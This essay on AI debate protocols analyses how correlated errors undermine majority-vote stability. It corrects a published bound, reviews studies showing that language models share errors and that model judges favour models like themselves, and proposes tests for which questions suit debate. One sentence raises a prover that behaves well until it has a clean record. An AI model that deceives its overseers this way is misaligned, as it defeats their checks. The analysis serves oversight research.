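A prover could also choose pieces of evidence that share a flaw. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an online note, works out how this would affect a majority vote. The note is unreviewed, and its author says nobody who works on debate protocols has checked it.

The note's example is correct. Each piece of evidence has the same error rate, δ, but all the errors come from one blind spot, such as a flawed source that every piece relies on. The pieces therefore always fail together, and adding more does not help. A judge who checks one piece at a time cannot notice this, because each has the same error rate as independent evidence would.

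How much a shared blind spot matters depends on δ. In the earlier example with n at 41 million, the 2025 paper's threshold for independent evidence requires each piece to fail less than once in a billion times, and a blind spot that caused errors no more often than that would hardly matter. But real evidence is never that reliable. If each piece is right only two-thirds of the time, a majority of 101 independent pieces fails less than once in 1,000 times, but a majority of 101 pieces that share a blind spot fails one time in three.

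The note then asks how bad things could be if a judge knew only δ and the correlation, c, between the errors of any two pieces. Let Q be the probability that a piece is wrong, given the state of whatever hidden causes the pieces share. Q varies with that state, has an average of δ and, because the pieces are otherwise independent, has a variance of cδ(1 − δ). With very many pieces, the majority is wrong when Q is above one half. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a quantity with a known average and variance can be that far above its average. It gives

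P(majority wrong) ≤ cδ(1 − δ) / [cδ(1 − δ) + (½ − δ)²].

The note states that this bound is tight and that the blind spot is the worst case. Both statements need correcting. To reach the bound, Q must be just over one half in the bad state and take a single lower value the rest of the time. That lower value would have to be negative if c were above (½ − δ)/(1 − δ), which is 0.44 when δ is 10%. Beyond that point the formula overstates the danger, and the true worst case is

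3δ − 2[δ² + cδ(1 − δ)].

The table compares the two for pieces that are each wrong 10% of the time.

| Correlation of errors | The note's bound | True worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.44 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 28% | 15% |
| 1 (the blind spot) | 36% | 10% |

The most dangerous flaw is therefore one that occurs 20% of the time and leaves each piece of evidence slightly worse than a coin toss, rather than one that makes every piece fail. Each piece is still wrong only 10% of the time overall, but the majority is wrong twice as often.

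The first row shows why the effective number of sources is a poor guide to how safe a vote is. By that formula, evidence with a correlation of 0.01 is worth up to 100 independent pieces. A majority of 100 independent pieces would practically never be wrong, but the majority in this row could be wrong about once in 180 times.

As a partial defence, the note suggests estimating the correlation c from past debates and distrusting any vote whose worst case is too high. The bound is still safe to use for this because it errs on the side of caution. But estimating c takes a lot of data. If two pieces are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong in 1% of cases if they are independent and 1.45% if their errors correlate at 0.05. To distinguish these rates by two standard errors, a judge would need about 2,000 past pairs whose correct answers are known. Unsettled scientific questions may provide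 none, and as the note points out, a patient prover could behave well until it had a clean record.

### Errors that language models share

Correlated errors are a practical concern if language models gather the evidence, interpret it or stand in for human judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

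Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also had nine models judge other models' answers, and each judge favoured models whose mistakes resembled its own. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the small model scored 41% and the larger one 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test.

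Some of this agreement may come from faults in the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, all the good models will make the same "error", and such questions account for a larger share of an accurate model's mistakes. Newer models have also overtaken those in both studies, but tests published in 2026 support the same conclusion. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined panels of models acting as judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on two sets of questions. The last column of the table shows the effective number of sources, calculated with the formula from their correlations.

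| Source | Models | Average correlation of errors | Count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 6 leading judges | about 0.42 | 1.9 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 forecasters | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* | 15 leading models | 0.38–0.46 | 2.0–2.4 |

Errors among human forecasters typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

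These averages, which measure only how pairs of models err together, badly underestimate how often the whole panel fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, all 15 models were wrong on about 3% of the questions in each set. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlations predicted 0.1% for one set and 0.5% for the other. The counts are small, at 16 questions out of 480 and 6 out of 200, but the gap is too large for chance to explain.

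A majority vote can even be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to identify which model was right on a given question.

Mixing different kinds of model may help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of only 0.07 between leading judges and judges whose weights anyone can download. By the same formula, a pair with one of each would count as 1.9 independent judges, about the same as six leading judges. But the formula assumes that all the judges are equally accurate, and the downloadable ones were less accurate on that test.

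These errors were in answers to test questions, and they do not carry over to all the evidence in a debate. The errors in satellite and seafloor measurements of plate speeds don't become correlated because one AI system cites both. Correlated errors are a greater danger when the same system interprets every measurement, or when the evidence consists of the system's own arguments.

Using very different models for the two debaters would also weaken the estimator's protection against hidden flaws, which depends on the two knowing similar things. But similar debaters can keep each other honest and still make the same mistakes, so the variety has to come from the evidence and the judges.

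### Four tests applied to five questions

Four tests bring together what a debate would need from a scientific question:

1. Do several lines of evidence bear on the claim?
2. Does the claim survive the loss of any one of them?
3. Do their errors have separate sources?
4. Can the debater answer each part correctly, and can a person judge it?

The first three concern stability and independence. The fourth comes from the requirement that an honest prover know the answer to every subclaim. The table gives rough verdicts for five questions, with the HDL question judged at two dates.

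| Question | Several lines | Survives loss of one | Separate errors | Answerable and judgeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do atoms exist? (evidence of 1913) | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Is climate sensitivity above 2 °C? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| What exactly is climate sensitivity? | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Does raising HDL cholesterol protect the heart? (2009) | One main kind | Any study, but not the kind | No | No |
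| The same question (2017) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Is the result of one new experiment true? | No | No | Does not apply | Sometimes |

The argument for atoms is the most stable. Perrin's methods shared some inputs, but one could discard either all the Brownian experiments or all the radioactive ones and still have a good case. A person can also judge many parts of the argument, such as whether two ways of counting alpha particles gave the same number.

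The claim that climate sensitivity exceeds 2 °C passes the second test, because the probability stays at about 95% or more whichever line of evidence Sherwood and colleagues left out. Whether it passes the third test is less certain, because all three lines depend partly on climate models. The fourth test is harder still to pass, because a debate would have to cover the technical choices that separate Lewis's estimate from the Sherwood team's, and a person without training may be unable to judge them.

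A question about the exact value fails for the simpler reason that nobody knows it. Given the published range, a claim that the sensitivity is between 3.0 and 3.2 °C has about one chance in eight of being true. Asking whether the value is above some threshold helps only if the threshold is far from the best estimate. With a threshold of 3 °C, leaving out the historical record changes which answer is more likely.

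The 2009 evidence on HDL didn't depend on any single study, but it depended on a design that all the studies shared. By 2017, both genetic evidence and drug trials counted against a substantial benefit, and either would have been persuasive alone. Someone who judged the 2009 evidence by counting studies would have been confident and wrong, so whoever applies the third test needs to understand how the studies could fail.

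A single new experiment fails the first two tests, however careful it is. A debate could usefully check its analysis but could not replicate the experiment. About half of the published claims in the SCORE project replicated with new data. On such questions, an honest debater should often argue that the evidence does not yet settle the matter, and a prover might be able to defend that claim stably.

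The tests favour claims about whether something exists, which direction an effect takes or whether a quantity is far above a threshold. They count against precise values and recent results. A question can move from one group to the other as researchers add new kinds of evidence.

### Which topics qualify

These verdicts come from five chosen examples, so they cannot show how common suitable questions are. AISI asks which topics researchers should expect to meet a condition like the 2025 paper's independent supporting evidence, and how to test whether a given topic does. It recommends starting with areas where people will use AI most and need accurate answers, such as engineering, mathematics and scientific research. It also suggests that abstract argument may need a different notion of independence than evidence from large experimental databases.

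No study seems to have measured how often scientific questions meet the condition. The many-analyst projects come closest, but they varied only the analysis of one dataset and included no other lines of evidence. A direct test could borrow their sampling method and draw claims at random from papers old enough for later work to have settled them. Researchers would then list the lines of evidence available at the time and record which ones failed and whether they failed together. Random sampling would avoid choosing cases because they converged, although settled claims may be easier than those that remain open.

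Human judges would need testing too. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim can accurately say whether the pieces are independent. AISI notes that people's systematic biases are highly correlated across judges and over time, so adding more judges may not help. Barnes would like experiments that use well-informed, well-trained judges and count debate as a success only if it yields the correct answer very reliably. Irving thinks most experiments since hers have been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments.

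Debaters might instead argue about independence, as AISI also proposes. A prover who cites two measurements would then have to give evidence that they share no source of error. For the plate speeds, the prover could settle this quickly by listing the instruments each method used and showing the table of dates that only one of them relied on. For three lines of evidence that all rely on climate models, arguing about independence could take longer than the original debate.
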